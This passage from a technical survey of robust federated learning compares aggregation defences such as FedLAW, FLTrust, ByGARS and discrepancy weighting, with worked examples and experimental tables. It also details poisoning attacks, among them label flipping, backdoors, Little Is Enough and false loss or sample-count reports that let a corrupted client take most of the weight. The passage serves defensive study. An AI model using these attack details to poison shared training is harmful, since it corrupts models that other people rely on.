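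With s = 3 and t = 1/3, the server excludes Client 4 and gives the others equal weight. Their average gradient is −2, so the new model is 1.0, halfway to the clean clients' best model of 2.0. If the cap were 0.4, the three clean clients would have weights of 0.33, 0.31 and 0.36.

If the server used only the losses, it would keep Clients 1, 3 and 4 and exclude Client 2, the clean client with the highest loss. The new model would then be 0.3, which is worse than the 0.5 from a plain average of all four. Client 2 would still have the highest loss in later rounds, so the server would keep excluding it. Each round would move the model only a sixth of the remaining distance to 1.8, while FedLAW halves the distance to 2.0.

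The result depends on the step size, because the alignment is multiplied by γ and the loss isn't. With γ = 0.01 instead of 0.5, the alignments in the first round are only about 0.02 in size. Alignment minus loss is then −2.38 for Client 2, which is clean, and −2.00 for Client 4, whose gradient is reversed, so FedLAW also excludes Client 2 and keeps Client 4. Gradients can correct a misleading loss only if the step is large enough or the clean clients' losses are close together.

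### Comparison with a method that uses only losses

Parsa and colleagues compared FedLAW with a baseline based on block successive upper-bound minimisation (BSUM), a standard method that alternates between groups of unknowns. The baseline forms the same trial model as FedLAW but holds it fixed while choosing the weights. The objective is then linear in the weights, so the clients with the lowest losses get the maximum weight t until the total reaches one. To keep the comparison fair, the baseline also returns to the original θ and applies its new weights there.

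They ran both methods on MNIST with four malicious clients out of ten and very heterogeneous data. FedLAW matched or exceeded BSUM's accuracy under all four attacks. Its advantage was largest when some or all of the malicious clients reversed their gradients. Both methods eventually pushed the malicious clients' weights close to zero, but FedLAW did so earlier.

This supports using gradients, although the two methods also differ in how they update the weights. BSUM switches immediately to the weights that are best for the trial model, while FedLAW moves gradually from the old weights. Parsa and colleagues themselves describe updates like BSUM's as too aggressive. Removing only the alignment term from FedLAW's score would test the value of the gradients more directly.

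### Costs

Each round needs two exchanges between the server and the clients, while FedAvg needs one. In the published algorithm, clients also repeat their local training at the trial model, so they do about twice the computation.

The server must store every client's first gradient until it has computed the new weights, so its memory use grows with the number of clients times the number of parameters. With 200 clients and four bytes per number, the gradients take up 800 megabytes for a model with a million parameters and 800 gigabytes for one with a billion. Choosing and capping the weights takes little computation because it involves only one number per client. The server also needs individual gradients, so it can't run FedLAW on the averages that secure aggregation provides.

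Parsa and colleagues argue that the second exchange needn't double the total communication, because better weights help the model converge in fewer rounds. They report that FedLAW was more accurate than other methods after the same number of exchanges. But in their main experiments, every method made 200 updates to the global model on MNIST and 400 on CIFAR-10. If each FedLAW update took two exchanges, FedLAW used twice as much communication as the other methods in those experiments.

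### The resilience theorem

The main theorem limits how far malicious clients can pull FedLAW's combined gradient F = Σ_i α_i g_i from g, the average of the honest clients' expected gradients. It has the following conditions:

- The number of Byzantine clients, f, satisfies 2f + 2 ≤ N.
- No Byzantine gradient is longer than the longest honest one.
- A client's gradient can't change faster than a fixed multiple ℓ of the change in θ.
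- The step size γ is at most 1/ℓ and at most C/(2ℓ‖g‖²), with C as defined below.
- The server uses the weights that exactly minimise FedLAW's objective.

The theorem also requires limits on how much honest clients differ. H² bounds the mean squared distance between their expected gradients and g, and K² bounds the difference between the squared length of any one of these gradients and ‖g‖². The variance of a client's gradient is at most dσ², where d is the number of parameters. On average, the honest clients' expected losses differ from their mean by at most ε.

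Clients compute gradients on random batches of n samples, which adds an error of at most e = R √(2 log(2d/δ)/n), where R limits how far the gradient of a single sample can be from the client's full gradient. With probability at least 1 − δ,

‖E[F] − g‖ ≤ √(2f [ε/γ + C + γℓ(H²/2 + K²/2 + dσ² + e²)]) + 2fH/√(N − f) + e

where E[F] is the expected value of F and

C = 2H² + 4K² f/(N − f) + 2dσ² (2N − f − 2)/(N − f) + 2e² N/(N − f)

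This version assumes that clients report their losses honestly. A second theorem allows false losses but gives a larger bound. If the right-hand side, r, is smaller than ‖g‖, then E[F] points in roughly the same direction as g, and the sine of the angle between them is at most r/‖g‖.

#### How much the bound says

The bound separates the sources of error and shows that larger batches reduce the sampling error e, but it is loose. Because C is at least 2H², the right-hand side is at least 2H√f even if all the other quantities are zero, so the guarantee about direction requires ‖g‖ to exceed 2H√f.

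Highly heterogeneous data fail this condition even with one corrupted client. In the untrained softmax-regression model from the previous section, the average clean gradient has length 0.3. If nine-tenths of each client's images show one digit and the rest are spread evenly over the other nine, H is 0.8. The bound is then at least 1.6, more than five times the length of the average clean gradient.

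The bound also grows with the number of corrupted clients, even if their share stays the same. With 40% of clients corrupted, 2√f is 4 for ten clients and about 18 for 200. Allouah and colleagues rate aggregation rules by a coefficient κ, whose lower limit, f/(N − 2f), instead depends only on the share of corrupted clients.

The term ε/γ reflects the problem with small steps shown in the four-client example. If γ = 0.01 and clean clients' losses differ from their average by only 0.01, this term equals 1. With 80 Byzantine clients, this term alone brings the bound to √160 ≈ 12.6. Parsa and colleagues measured ε with many malicious clients and extremely heterogeneous data, and describe it as typically very small.

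#### Which weights the proof covers

The proof sets s = N − f and t = 1/(N − f), which forces equal weights on exactly N − f clients. The theorem therefore covers the choice of clients but not the unequal weighting that Parsa and colleagues present as FedLAW's advantage over methods that only remove clients.

Another theorem shows that if β shrinks towards zero in a suitable way, FedLAW's weights settle at a critical point of its objective as training continues. The model then ends up near a point where the weighted loss has zero slope, or near the best model if the losses are strongly convex. But with s = N − f and t = 1/(N − f), the allowed weights are isolated points, one for each choice of N − f clients, so all of them are critical points, including those that give weight to malicious clients.

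The weights may also stop changing because excluded clients can't return. A selected client starts the next round with a weight of 1/(N − f), and an excluded one starts with zero. The excluded client can replace the selected one only if its alignment minus loss is higher by more than 1/((N − f)β). With 120 selected clients, the required lead is 0.83 at β = 0.01 and 83 at β = 0.0001, so at very small β the choice made in the first round is practically permanent.

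### Experiments with 200 clients

Parsa and colleagues tested FedLAW on MNIST with a three-layer fully connected network and on CIFAR-10 with a four-layer convolutional network. They divided 200 clients into ten groups of 20, one for each label. They assigned each image to the group for its label with probability q, and otherwise to one of the other nine groups at random. They set q to 0.6 for moderate heterogeneity and 0.9 for high heterogeneity.

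Between 10% and 40% of the clients were malicious, and they filled whole groups, so at 40% they made up four entire groups. In that case, with q = 0.9, the clean clients held less than 7% of the images for each of four of the ten labels, so even a perfect defence would have had few images from which to learn those classes. Parsa and colleagues chose this arrangement because it is one of the hardest, and they found that it harms FedAvg much more than spreading the malicious clients at random.

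They used five attacks:

- Label flipping changes each label b to 9 − b.
- In the reversed-gradient attack, clients compute their gradients honestly and then change the sign.
- The backdoor attack puts a black square on each training image and gives the image a random label.
- The double attack has half of the malicious clients reverse their gradients in the second round, and the other half send noisy parameters in the fifth.
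- In Little Is Enough (LIE), all malicious clients send the same vector, which is the average update plus a small multiple of the standard deviation of each parameter.

The table gives the accuracy on MNIST for the hardest setting, with 40% of clients malicious and q = 0.9. Bulyan selects updates with Krum and then refines them with a median-based rule. Centred clipping limits how far each update can be from a reference point.

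| Attack | FedLAW (%) | Best other method (%) | Median (%) | FedAvg (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label flipping | 87.5 | 87.5 (Bulyan) | 72.8 | 56.1 |
| Reversed gradients | 87.4 | 83.8 (Bulyan) | 52.1 | 10.0 |
| Backdoor | 87.9 | 81.5 (centred clipping) | 67.9 | 79.7 |
| Double | 87.5 | 85.5 (Bulyan) | 76.7 | 68.3 |
| LIE | 70.1 | 84.2 (FedAvg) | 56.0 | 84.2 |

FedLAW's accuracy was nearly the same under the first four attacks, while Bulyan fell to 33.9% under the backdoor attack. FedLAW's consistency is more impressive than its lead over the best competitor, because the server's operator doesn't know which attack to expect.

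The differences were much smaller under milder conditions. With 10% of clients flipping labels at q = 0.6, FedLAW and undefended FedAvg both reached about 92.6%. At the same q, with 40% of clients malicious, RFA did slightly better than FedLAW against the double attack (93.6% vs. 92.3%).

On CIFAR-10, FedLAW's advantage over Bulyan under label flipping generally grew with the share of malicious clients:

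| Accuracy (%) on CIFAR-10 | 10% malicious | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedLAW, q = 0.6 | 74.6 | 73.2 | 72.4 | 70.5 |
| Bulyan, q = 0.6 | 73.5 | 70.6 | 68.6 | 62.2 |
| FedAvg, q = 0.6 | 72.2 | 67.6 | 52.2 | 51.2 |
| FedLAW, q = 0.9 | 66.9 | 64.9 | 62.4 | 58.9 |
| Bulyan, q = 0.9 | 64.9 | 61.8 | 60.0 | 53.6 |
| FedAvg, q = 0.9 | 61.7 | 54.9 | 48.6 | 41.2 |

At q = 0.6 with 40% malicious clients, FedLAW reached 70.5%, compared with 62.2% for Bulyan, the best of the other methods. Against reversed gradients at q = 0.9, with the same share of malicious clients, FedLAW reached 59.38% and Bulyan was again second with 56.24%. Bulyan's guarantee holds only when fewer than a quarter of the clients are malicious, so the runs with 30% and 40% are outside the conditions it was designed for.

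#### Why LIE did so much damage

Under LIE with 40% of clients malicious, FedLAW scored 14 points lower than using no defence. With 10% or 20% malicious, it matched FedAvg or did slightly better. Parsa and colleagues point out that LIE's updates stay close to the honest average, so each does little harm and even FedAvg performs well.

FedLAW may lose accuracy because of how it scores agreement. All 80 malicious clients send the same vector, like the four clients with identical gradients in the ten-client example above, while the clean clients' updates differ widely. If the server keeps all 80 and fills the other 40 places with clean clients, the malicious clients have two-thirds of the weight, compared with 40% in FedAvg. This larger share may make an otherwise mild attack much more harmful.

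#### How much unequal weights contributed

Parsa and colleagues credit FedLAW's results both to removing malicious clients and to adjusting the weights of the rest, but their settings leave little room for adjustment. They set s to the true number of clean clients and cap each weight at t = 1/(s − 10). With 120 clean clients, the cap is 1/110, only 9% above an equal share, and with 180 it is 6% above. The server can also drop up to ten more clients.

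The data split leaves even less for the weights to achieve. When malicious clients fill the group for some label, that label makes up about the same small share of every clean client's images, 1.1% at q = 0.9, so reweighting the clean clients can't raise it. Equal weights already balance the labels of the remaining groups. FedLAW's lead in these experiments therefore probably comes mainly from which clients it excludes. Rerunning it with t = 1/s, which forces equal weights, would show how much adjusting the weights adds.

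#### Detecting the malicious clients

Parsa and colleagues also counted a client as detected if its weight fell to 0.0001 or less. Under label flipping, reversed gradients and the backdoor attack, FedLAW often detected nearly all the malicious clients and generally classified at least 92% of all clients correctly.

It did less well against the double attack. On MNIST at q = 0.6 with 10% of clients malicious, it detected 14 of the 20 malicious clients (70%) and wrongly excluded six clean ones, so it classified 94% of all clients correctly. The server has to exclude at least 20 clients, so when it misses a malicious client it excludes a clean one instead. The 94% is less impressive than it sounds, because flagging no clients would have classified 90% correctly.

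FedLAW detected 90% of the malicious clients under the double attack on CIFAR-10, with q = 0.9 and 40% of clients malicious. About 15% of the clients it flagged were clean.

### Settings and the number of corrupted clients

FedLAW needs values for β, s and t. Parsa and colleagues varied β from 0.00001 to 0.01, with 40% of clients flipping labels at q = 0.9. On MNIST, accuracy was between 86.3% and 87.7% for β of about 0.0006 or more. At smaller values it averaged between 82.5% and 85.2%, and for most of these values the standard deviation between runs was four to seven points. A poor first selection that the weights can't correct later would produce this kind of variation, but the experiment doesn't establish the cause. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was between 53.9% and 59.7%, with no clear trend.

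The server received the exact share of malicious clients in all the main experiments. Krum and the trimmed mean had the same advantage, but the median and RFA did not. If only an upper limit on f is known, Parsa and colleagues suggest setting s to N minus that limit. If nothing is known about f, they suggest starting with s = N and lowering it gradually during training, so that the server doesn't exclude clients too early.

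The server then has to decide how far to lower s. They propose choosing the final value by cross-validation, comparing settings by their accuracy on data held out from training. In their experiments, they held out 10% of each dataset to tune β and the adjustable settings of other methods. As with ARFL's λ, a real server may have no clean data for this, and if the clients supplied the data, some of its labels could be wrong too.

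## Setting the weights with a small trusted dataset

A server with a few samples whose labels are known to be correct could use them to choose FedLAW's s or ARFL's λ. It could also test the clients' models on them directly, without relying on the losses clients report or assuming that most clients are clean. In the earlier five-against-five example, ten correctly labelled digits would be enough to distinguish the two groups, because a model that has learned the true labels gets them all right and a model that has learned the rule b → 9 − b gets them all wrong. The test would work just as well if nine clients followed the wrong rule, so the limit of one half no longer applies.

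### Discrepancy from a reference set

Konstantinov and Lampert (2019), in *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources*, compare each client's data with a small reference set drawn from the target distribution, the one on which the model should do well. Let L_T(θ) be the average loss on the reference set. The discrepancy of client i is the largest difference that any model in the class can show between the two datasets:

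d_i = max over θ of |L_i(θ) − L_T(θ)|

They prove that if a model minimises the weighted training loss, then with probability at least 1 − δ its expected loss on the target distribution exceeds the best possible by at most

4 Σ_i α_i R_i + 2 Σ_i α_i d_i + 6C √(log(4/δ)/2) · √(Σ_i α_i²/m_i)

where R_i and C have the same meaning as in ARFL's bound and d_i is the discrepancy between the true distributions. ARFL's bound descends from this one, and Li and colleagues cite the paper. But this one concerns the loss on clean data instead of on the weighted mixture. A corrupted client raises it through d_i, so no separate assumption about the client's loss is necessary.

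The server estimates each d_i from samples and chooses the weights that

minimise Σ_i α_i d_i + λ √(Σ_i α_i²/m_i), with α_i ≥ 0 and Σ_i α_i = 1

The reference set can serve as an extra source with a discrepancy of zero. A very large λ still gives the FedAvg weights, as in ARFL, but a λ near zero puts all the weight on the reference set. Konstantinov and Lampert choose λ by cross-validation on the reference data, which ARFL's server doesn't have.

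#### Estimating the discrepancy

With two classes, training one classifier can replace the search over all models. The classifier is trained on the reference data together with the client's data after all the client's labels are flipped, with equal weight on each dataset. If it does well on both, it must do badly on the client's original labels, so the discrepancy is large. With error rates as the loss, the estimated discrepancy is 1 minus the sum of the classifier's error rates on the flipped data and the reference data.

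Suppose the classes are balanced and a classifier can learn them perfectly. If the client's labels are clean, its flipped labels are all the opposite of the reference labels, so the two error rates sum to 1 and the discrepancy is 0. If the client's labels are all reversed, flipping corrects them, so both error rates are 0 and the discrepancy is 1. If the labels are shuffled, they remain shuffled after flipping, so the error rates are 0 and 0.5 and the discrepancy is 0.5.

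This works only if the models can't memorise individual samples. A large neural network could fit both the reference labels and the flipped labels, which would give even a clean client a discrepancy near 1. Konstantinov and Lampert used linear classifiers in their experiments.

The server doesn't need to see the clients' data. It can send the reference set to each client and let the client compute its own discrepancy, but then the server must again trust the client to report honestly, unless secure hardware guarantees the computation. Alternatively, the server can keep the reference set private and run the search itself, using gradients it requests from each client.

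#### Experiments with up to 59 corrupted sources

In one experiment, the task was to classify reviews of 957 Amazon products as positive or negative. For each product in turn, the learner had 100 trusted reviews of that product and 100 reviews of each of the other products. Discrepancy weighting had an average error of 28.9%, compared with 30.1% for training on the trusted reviews alone and 31.2% for training on all the reviews pooled together. The median-based methods had errors of about 33%.

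The other experiment used animal photographs, divided into a reference set of 500 and 59 sources of 500 each. Konstantinov and Lampert tested 85 attributes, such as whether the animal is black, each with six kinds of corruption, including shuffled labels, labels all set to one class and blurred images. The table shows how many of the 510 combinations had discrepancy weighting clearly ahead of each of three other methods, meaning that the gap exceeded the sum of the two standard deviations. It was never clearly worse than any of the three.

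| Corrupted sources, of 59 | Better than reference set alone | Better than pooling all data | Better than geometric median of local models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 505 | 115 | 32 |
| 30 | 487 | 370 | 338 |
| 50 | 442 | 468 | 504 |
| 55 | 325 | 479 | 502 |
| 59 | 0 | 484 | 497 |

With 50 of 59 sources corrupted, the nine clean ones still improved results over the reference set alone in most cases. With all 59 corrupted, the method did about as well as the reference set alone, which is the best possible result in that case. With only ten corrupted, the geometric median, which uses no trusted data, usually did about as well as the method.

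### Similarity to the server's own update

Discrepancy weighting sets the weights once, before training. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, instead have the server act as an extra client that trains on the trusted data in every round:

1. The server sends θ to the clients, and client i returns its update u_i = θ_i − θ.
2. The server trains from the same θ on the trusted set and obtains its own update u_0.
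3. It computes the cosine of the angle between each client's update and its own, c_i = u_i · u_0 / (‖u_i‖ ‖u_0‖), and sets negative values to zero. The weights are α_i = max(0, c_i) / Σ_j max(0, c_j).
4. It rescales every update to the length of u_0 and takes the weighted average: θ_new = θ + a Σ_i α_i (‖u_0‖/‖u_i‖) u_i, where a is the learning rate.

Suppose a model has two parameters and the server's own update is (1, 0). Clients 1 and 2 have clean but different data, and Client 3 sends a very long update in a harmful direction.

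| Client | Update | Cosine | Weight | Rescaled update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | 0.57 | (0.8, 0.6) |
| 2 | (1.2, −1.6) | 0.6 | 0.43 | (0.6, −0.8) |
| 3 | (−30, 40) | −0.6 | 0 | (−0.6, 0.8) |

The weighted average is (0.71, 0), while a plain average of the three updates would be (−9.3, 13). Adding more clients like Client 3 would not change the weighted average, because their weights would also be zero.

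Cao and colleagues tested what each step contributes, using handwritten digits with 20% of clients malicious. Without the cut-off at zero, the error under label flipping was 90% instead of 5%. Without the rescaling, an attack with greatly enlarged updates raised the error to 94%. Including the server's update in the average, with a trust score of 1, raised the error from 5% to 7% without an attack, and to 94% under an attack designed against the method.

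The next table covers clients that only have wrong labels. Each malicious client changes label b to K − 1 − b, where K is the number of classes. The trusted set has 100 samples. The activity data come from phone sensors, and the tissue data are images from patients with bowel cancer.

| Test error (%) | FedAvg, clean | FedAvg, 20% flipped | Median, 20% flipped | FLTrust, 20% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
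| Digits | 4 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Clothing | 10 | 14 | 21 | 11 |
| CIFAR-10 | 16 | 21 | 45 | 18 |
| Activity | 3 | 17 | 5 | 4 |
| Tissue | 10 | 12 | 13 | 12 |

FLTrust removed most of the damage on the activity data and some of it on the other datasets, except the tissue images, where it did no better than FedAvg. Its advantage was much larger against manipulated updates, which raised FedAvg's error on CIFAR-10 to as much as 90% and FLTrust's to at most 20%.

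Cao and colleagues report that FLTrust tolerated existing attacks on digits with up to 90% of clients malicious. Under an attack optimised against FLTrust, they report that it tolerated roughly 40% to 60% malicious clients across their datasets.

Their theorem allows any number of malicious clients, but it is of little use for neural networks. It requires a strongly convex loss and a trusted set drawn from the same distribution as every client's data. Its bound on the error that remains after training grows roughly with √(d/n), where d is the number of parameters and n is the number of trusted samples. For a million parameters and 100 samples, that factor is 100. The bound doesn't shrink when clean clients have more data, so it doesn't show that using the clients is better than training on the trusted set alone.

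### Reputation scores that can be negative

FLTrust ignores a client whose update points the wrong way. But if the client always reverses its gradient, the server could reverse it back and use it. *ByGARS* (Regatti, Chen and Gupta, 2020) does this by using a reputation score q_i as each client's weight. The scores can be any real numbers, including negative numbers, and needn't sum to one.

All scores start at zero. Let g_i be client i's gradient and L_0 the loss on a random batch of trusted data. In each round, the server proceeds as follows:

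1. It forms a trial model θ′ = θ − γ Σ_i q_i g_i.
2. It computes the gradient of the trusted loss there and updates every score: q_i ← q_i + βγ g_i · ∇L_0(θ′).
3. It repeats these two steps, three times in the main experiments, and then applies the final scores to the original θ.

The product g_i · ∇L_0(θ′) resembles the alignment in FedLAW's score, but FedLAW compares each client with the clients' weighted average, which may itself be corrupted. ByGARS++, a variant that needs less computation, skips the trial model. It updates the scores with q_i ← (1 − β) q_i + β g_i · ∇L_0(θ) while the clients work on their next gradients.

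Suppose a client always sends −3 times its true gradient. Its score under ByGARS++ settles at −3 times that of a clean client, so the product of score and gradient points in the right direction, and the client has nine times the influence of a clean one. In the experiments, the server rescales all client gradients to the same length, which removes the extra influence.

#### What "any number of attackers" covers

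Regatti and colleagues claim their method is robust to any number of attackers, but their proof covers only clients that multiply an honest gradient by a random number. The distribution of that number must stay the same throughout training, and its mean must be non-zero for at least one client. Convergence to the best model also requires a strongly convex loss. Wrong labels don't generally multiply a gradient by a number, so the proof doesn't cover clients with mislabelled data.

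In the experiments, eight clients held equal random shares of the MNIST digits or CIFAR-10, and the server held 250 trusted samples. When all eight clients reversed their gradients on CIFAR-10, the method did as well as with no attack, which no method that only discards clients could do. It did reasonably well when six of the eight clients flipped labels, and it also coped with seven attackers using five different attacks.

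The Little Is Enough attack, in which malicious clients all send a slightly shifted average, was harder to defend against. When four of the eight clients attacked, ByGARS lost accuracy and ByGARS++ failed on both image datasets. A shifted average still points largely in the right direction, so comparing it with a trusted gradient gives little reason to reject it. Regatti and colleagues report that all clients received almost equal scores in this case.

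### Optimising the weights on proxy data

The server can also look for the weights that give the best model on its trusted data. Li, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Weighted Aggregation in Federated Learning with Neural Networks*, do this with a proxy dataset, their name for data that the server holds to represent the overall task. (This is the other method called FedLAW.) The new model is

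θ_new = φ Σ_i α_i θ_i

and the server chooses φ > 0 and the weights, which are non-negative and sum to one, to minimise the loss of θ_new on the proxy data. It starts from φ = 1 and the FedAvg weights, and improves all these numbers together by gradient descent. The clients do no extra work.

The factor φ is usually slightly below one, so it shrinks the model's parameters each round. This acts like weight decay, a standard way of keeping parameters small so that a network generalises better. On clean CIFAR-10 data, when the clients' data were alike, learning φ alone raised accuracy from 66.4% to 71.5%.

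That gain makes it hard to interpret the test with corrupted clients, whose training data had two labels swapped. The test compared the method with two other uses of the same proxy data, fine-tuning and distillation. Fine-tuning trains the averaged model on the proxy data, while distillation uses the data to train the averaged model to imitate the clients' models.

| Accuracy (%) | 25% corrupted | 50% | 75% |
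|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 63.4 | 61.1 | 58.2 |
| FedAvg with fine-tuning | 63.6 | 61.2 | 58.4 |
| Learned weights and φ | 67.9 | 66.7 | 63.9 |
| Distillation | 68.7 | 66.9 | 66.1 |

The learned weights and φ beat FedAvg by 4.5 to 5.7 points with corrupted clients. But the method also gained 4.4 points on clean CIFAR-10 data with a small convolutional network, so much of its lead may come from shrinking the parameters rather than from giving corrupted clients less weight. A run with learned weights and φ fixed at 1 would separate these effects. Distillation did slightly better at every level of corruption, so it is a strong alternative to learning weights when the server has proxy data.

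In *Selective Collaboration for Robust Federated Learning*, Tupitsa, Horváth and colleagues (2026) also obtain the weights by solving an auxiliary optimisation problem. Their method favours clients whose data distribution is relevant to a target objective.

### Validation data spread over the clients

If the server has no trusted data, the clients can test the models on their own data without sharing it. *Accelerating Federated Learning in Heterogeneous Data and Computational Environments* (2020) introduced *distributed validation weighting*, in which each client sets aside a small part of its data for testing, for example 5%. The server sends each client's model to all the other clients, which test it on the samples they set aside. The server then weights the model by the combined result. This avoids testing a client's model on that client's own wrong labels.

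The validation labels may still be wrong, because a corrupted client's set-aside samples come from the same bad data. Stripelis, Abram and Ambite (2022), in *Performance Weighting for Robust Federated Learning Against Corrupted Sources*, found that the choice of score then matters. They add up the results from all clients, compute the accuracy a_k for each of the K classes, and give client i's model the score

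p_i = (a_1 · a_2 · … · a_K)^(1/K), with α_i = p_i / Σ_j p_j

This is the geometric mean of the class accuracies, with any accuracy of zero replaced by 0.001 so that a single missing class doesn't reduce the whole score to zero.

Suppose six of ten clients label all their aeroplanes as birds, in both training and validation data. All clients hold the same number of images of each of ten classes, and every model perfectly learns the labels it was given. In the validation data, four clients' aeroplanes are then labelled correctly, and six clients' aeroplanes are labelled as birds.

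| Model trained on | Accuracy on "aeroplane" | Accuracy on "bird" | Overall accuracy | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 100% | 62.5% | 94% | 0.95 |
| Wrong labels | 0% | 100% | 96% | 0.50 |

The wrong models score higher on overall accuracy, because most of the clients that evaluate them share their error. The correct models score higher on the geometric mean, because only clean clients have samples labelled "aeroplane" and the wrong models misclassify all of those samples. The geometric mean gives the four clean clients 56% of the weight, compared with 40% under FedAvg.

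In Stripelis and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment with six of ten clients corrupted in this way, the geometric mean reached the accuracy of a federation of only clean clients, but took about 200 rounds instead of 100. It also reached that accuracy when three clients holding 71% of the data shuffled their labels, while FedAvg fell to about 25%.

This tolerance of a corrupted majority depends on the type of error. If seven of ten clients relabel each digit b as 9 − b, a correct model scores 30% on every class and a wrong one 70%, so the wrong models get more weight. Only trusted labels can prevent this. Stripelis and colleagues also assume that clients evaluate one another's models truthfully, and they tested only clients with similar data. Sending every model to every other client takes 90 transfers per round with ten clients and 9,900 with 100.

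### How many trusted samples are enough

When Cao and colleagues varied FLTrust's trusted set from 50 to 500 digit images, 100 were enough to bring its error under attack close to that of FedAvg with no attack. More images helped only slightly. ByGARS used 250 samples by default, and its accuracy also levelled off once the set was large enough.

A noisy server update can still give good weights if the noise lowers its cosine with every client's update by about the same factor. Suppose sampling noise makes u_0 about three times as long as its useful part and is spread evenly over a million parameters. The noise is then almost at right angles to every client's update. Cosines of 0.8 and 0.6 fall to about 0.25 and 0.19, but their ratio, and therefore the weights, hardly changes. Comparing directions in this way is much easier than learning a whole model from 100 samples.

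A biased trusted set is more dangerous than a small one, because its error doesn't cancel out. Cao and colleagues drew an increasing share of their 100 trusted samples from a single class. The clients' data were moderately heterogeneous, and 20% of clients were malicious in the runs with label flipping.

| FLTrust's test error (%), by share from one class | 10% (balanced) | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
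|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, no attack | 5 | 6 | 8 | 11 | 80 |
| Digits, label flipping | 5 | 8 | 10 | 25 | 89 |
| CIFAR-10, no attack | 18 | 18 | 21 | 90 | 90 |
| CIFAR-10, label flipping | 18 | 20 | 24 | 90 | 90 |

On CIFAR-10, a trusted set with 80 samples of one class led to an error of 90% even without an attacker, which is no better than guessing among the ten classes. FedAvg would have had an error of 16%.

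The evidence for the 2023 proxy-data method is mixed. Li, Lin and colleagues tested it with a proxy set in which some classes were much rarer than in the clients' data. When the clients had similar data, accuracy fell from 79.4% to 77.1%, still above FedAvg's 75.2%. When the clients' data differed, accuracy stayed at about 76.7%, but it dropped to 70.4%, below FedAvg's 73.5%, when the researchers sampled the rare classes more often to compensate. *FedLWS* (2025) reports that changing only the proxy set's class distribution can considerably reduce the method's performance, and proposes a way to compute the shrinking factor without proxy data.

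Bias can also come from how the data were collected. In the earlier example of ten hospitals, if the trusted scans all come from the common type of scanner, the server has no basis for judging the hospital with the unusual one. Adding a few checked scans from the unusual scanner would help more than hundreds from the common type. Cao and colleagues suggest having employees or hired workers create the trusted data. Regatti and colleagues also mention public datasets and samples that clients volunteer, but volunteered samples need checking because they may contain the same errors as the rest of the client's data.

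#### When the trusted set is enough by itself

When Cao and colleagues trained on only the trusted set of 100 digits, the error was 21%, compared with 5% when the clients took part. For the Amazon reviews, the gap was only 1.2 points, even with 956 other sources. A linear classifier for two classes needs much less training data than a neural network, so adding other data to 100 trusted samples helps it less.

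Konstantinov and Lampert's objective gives a rule for when outside data stop being useful. Start with all the weight on a reference set of m_T samples and move a little to client i. The discrepancy term rises at the rate d_i, and the chance term falls at the rate λ/√m_T. All the weight therefore stays on the reference set if

d_i ≥ λ/√m_T for every client

With λ = 1 and a discrepancy of 0.05 for every client, the clients get some weight until the reference set reaches 400 samples, then none. With discrepancies of 0.01, the threshold is 10,000 samples. The number of samples the clients hold doesn't affect the threshold.

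## What happens when corrupted clients try to keep their weight

ARFL relies on every client to report its sample count and its loss correctly. A client that follows the training procedure on bad data can keep its weight by misreporting either one. If it also chooses its data to mislead the server, or changes its update before sending it, it can get past methods that don't rely on reported numbers.

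### False sample counts

FedAvg, ARFL and RFA all give more weight to clients with more data, but the server can't count the samples because it never sees them. *Challenges and Approaches for Mitigating Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (2021) uses this gap in its "weight attack", in which clients exaggerate the size of their datasets. *Federated Learning* (2021), a survey from the viewpoint of signal processing, describes the wider problem that a faulty client can corrupt both its contribution and the way the server processes it.

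*Towards Federated Learning With Byzantine-Robust Client Weighting* (Portnoy, Tirosh and Hendler, 2020) measured the damage on MNIST, split very unevenly among 100 clients, and on the Shakespeare data. In one test, a single attacker claimed 10 million samples and sent back the server's model with the sign reversed. MNIST has only 60,000 training images, so this claim gave the attacker about 99.4% of the weight. The plain average, the weighted median and the weighted trimmed mean all quickly lost accuracy. A weighted median has half the weight on either side, so a client with 99.4% of the weight determines it alone.

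The server could ignore the counts, but this reduced accuracy even without an attack, especially with the median. Portnoy and colleagues instead reduce any count above a common limit to that limit. To set the limit, the server starts from the percentage of clients it expects to be corrupted. It then chooses the highest limit at which that percentage of clients, taken from those with the largest counts, together hold less than a set fraction of the total weight.

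Suppose nine clients hold 100 samples each and a tenth client claims to hold 10 million. To keep any single client to a quarter of the weight, the server caps every count at 300, because 300/(900 + 300) = 0.25. An honest client with 5,000 samples would also be counted as having 300. In the experiments, capping reduced accuracy only slightly when all clients were honest, and the median and trimmed mean withstood attacks by 10% of the clients. The plain average still needs other protection, because a Byzantine client can offset a small weight by sending a longer vector.

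A correct count can cause the same problem. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (2026) examines a medical image dataset in which one of six centres holds 53.4% of the training data. The weighted median and geometric median follow that centre almost exclusively even when all six are honest, and they adopt its update if it attacks.

In ARFL, a false sample count matters mainly through its effect on λ. The test for whether client k gets any weight, Σ_{i<k} m_i (L_k − L_i) < λ, doesn't include the client's own count. In the earlier example with five clients of 100 samples and losses of 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 2.0, the bad client's sum is 580, so with λ fixed at 500 it gets no weight however many samples it claims.

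However, Li and colleagues set λ = M in all their runs with corrupted data. If the server calculates M from the reported counts, a bad client that claims 1,000 samples raises both M and λ to 1,400. It then passes the test and gets a weight of 0.42. Fixing λ in advance, or cutting the counts before computing M, would prevent this.

### False losses

A corrupted client can get around ARFL more directly by reporting a false loss. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, corrupted clients had bad data but measured and reported their losses correctly. The next table shows the bad client's weight in the five-client example if it reports a false loss.

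| λ | Reports its true loss, 2.0 | Reports 0.4 | Reports 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| 500 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| 5,000 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.21 |

The strictest setting is the easiest to exploit. A small λ concentrates the weight on the clients with the lowest losses, so at λ = 50 a bad client that reports a loss of zero gets a weight of 0.90. One clean client gets the other 0.10, and the rest get nothing. The bad client then largely determines what the model learns, and its true loss may fall towards the value it reported.

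False sample counts make this worse. If the client reports a loss of zero and claims 1,000 samples, its weight is 0.98 at a fixed λ of 500.

#### Outlier tests and caps

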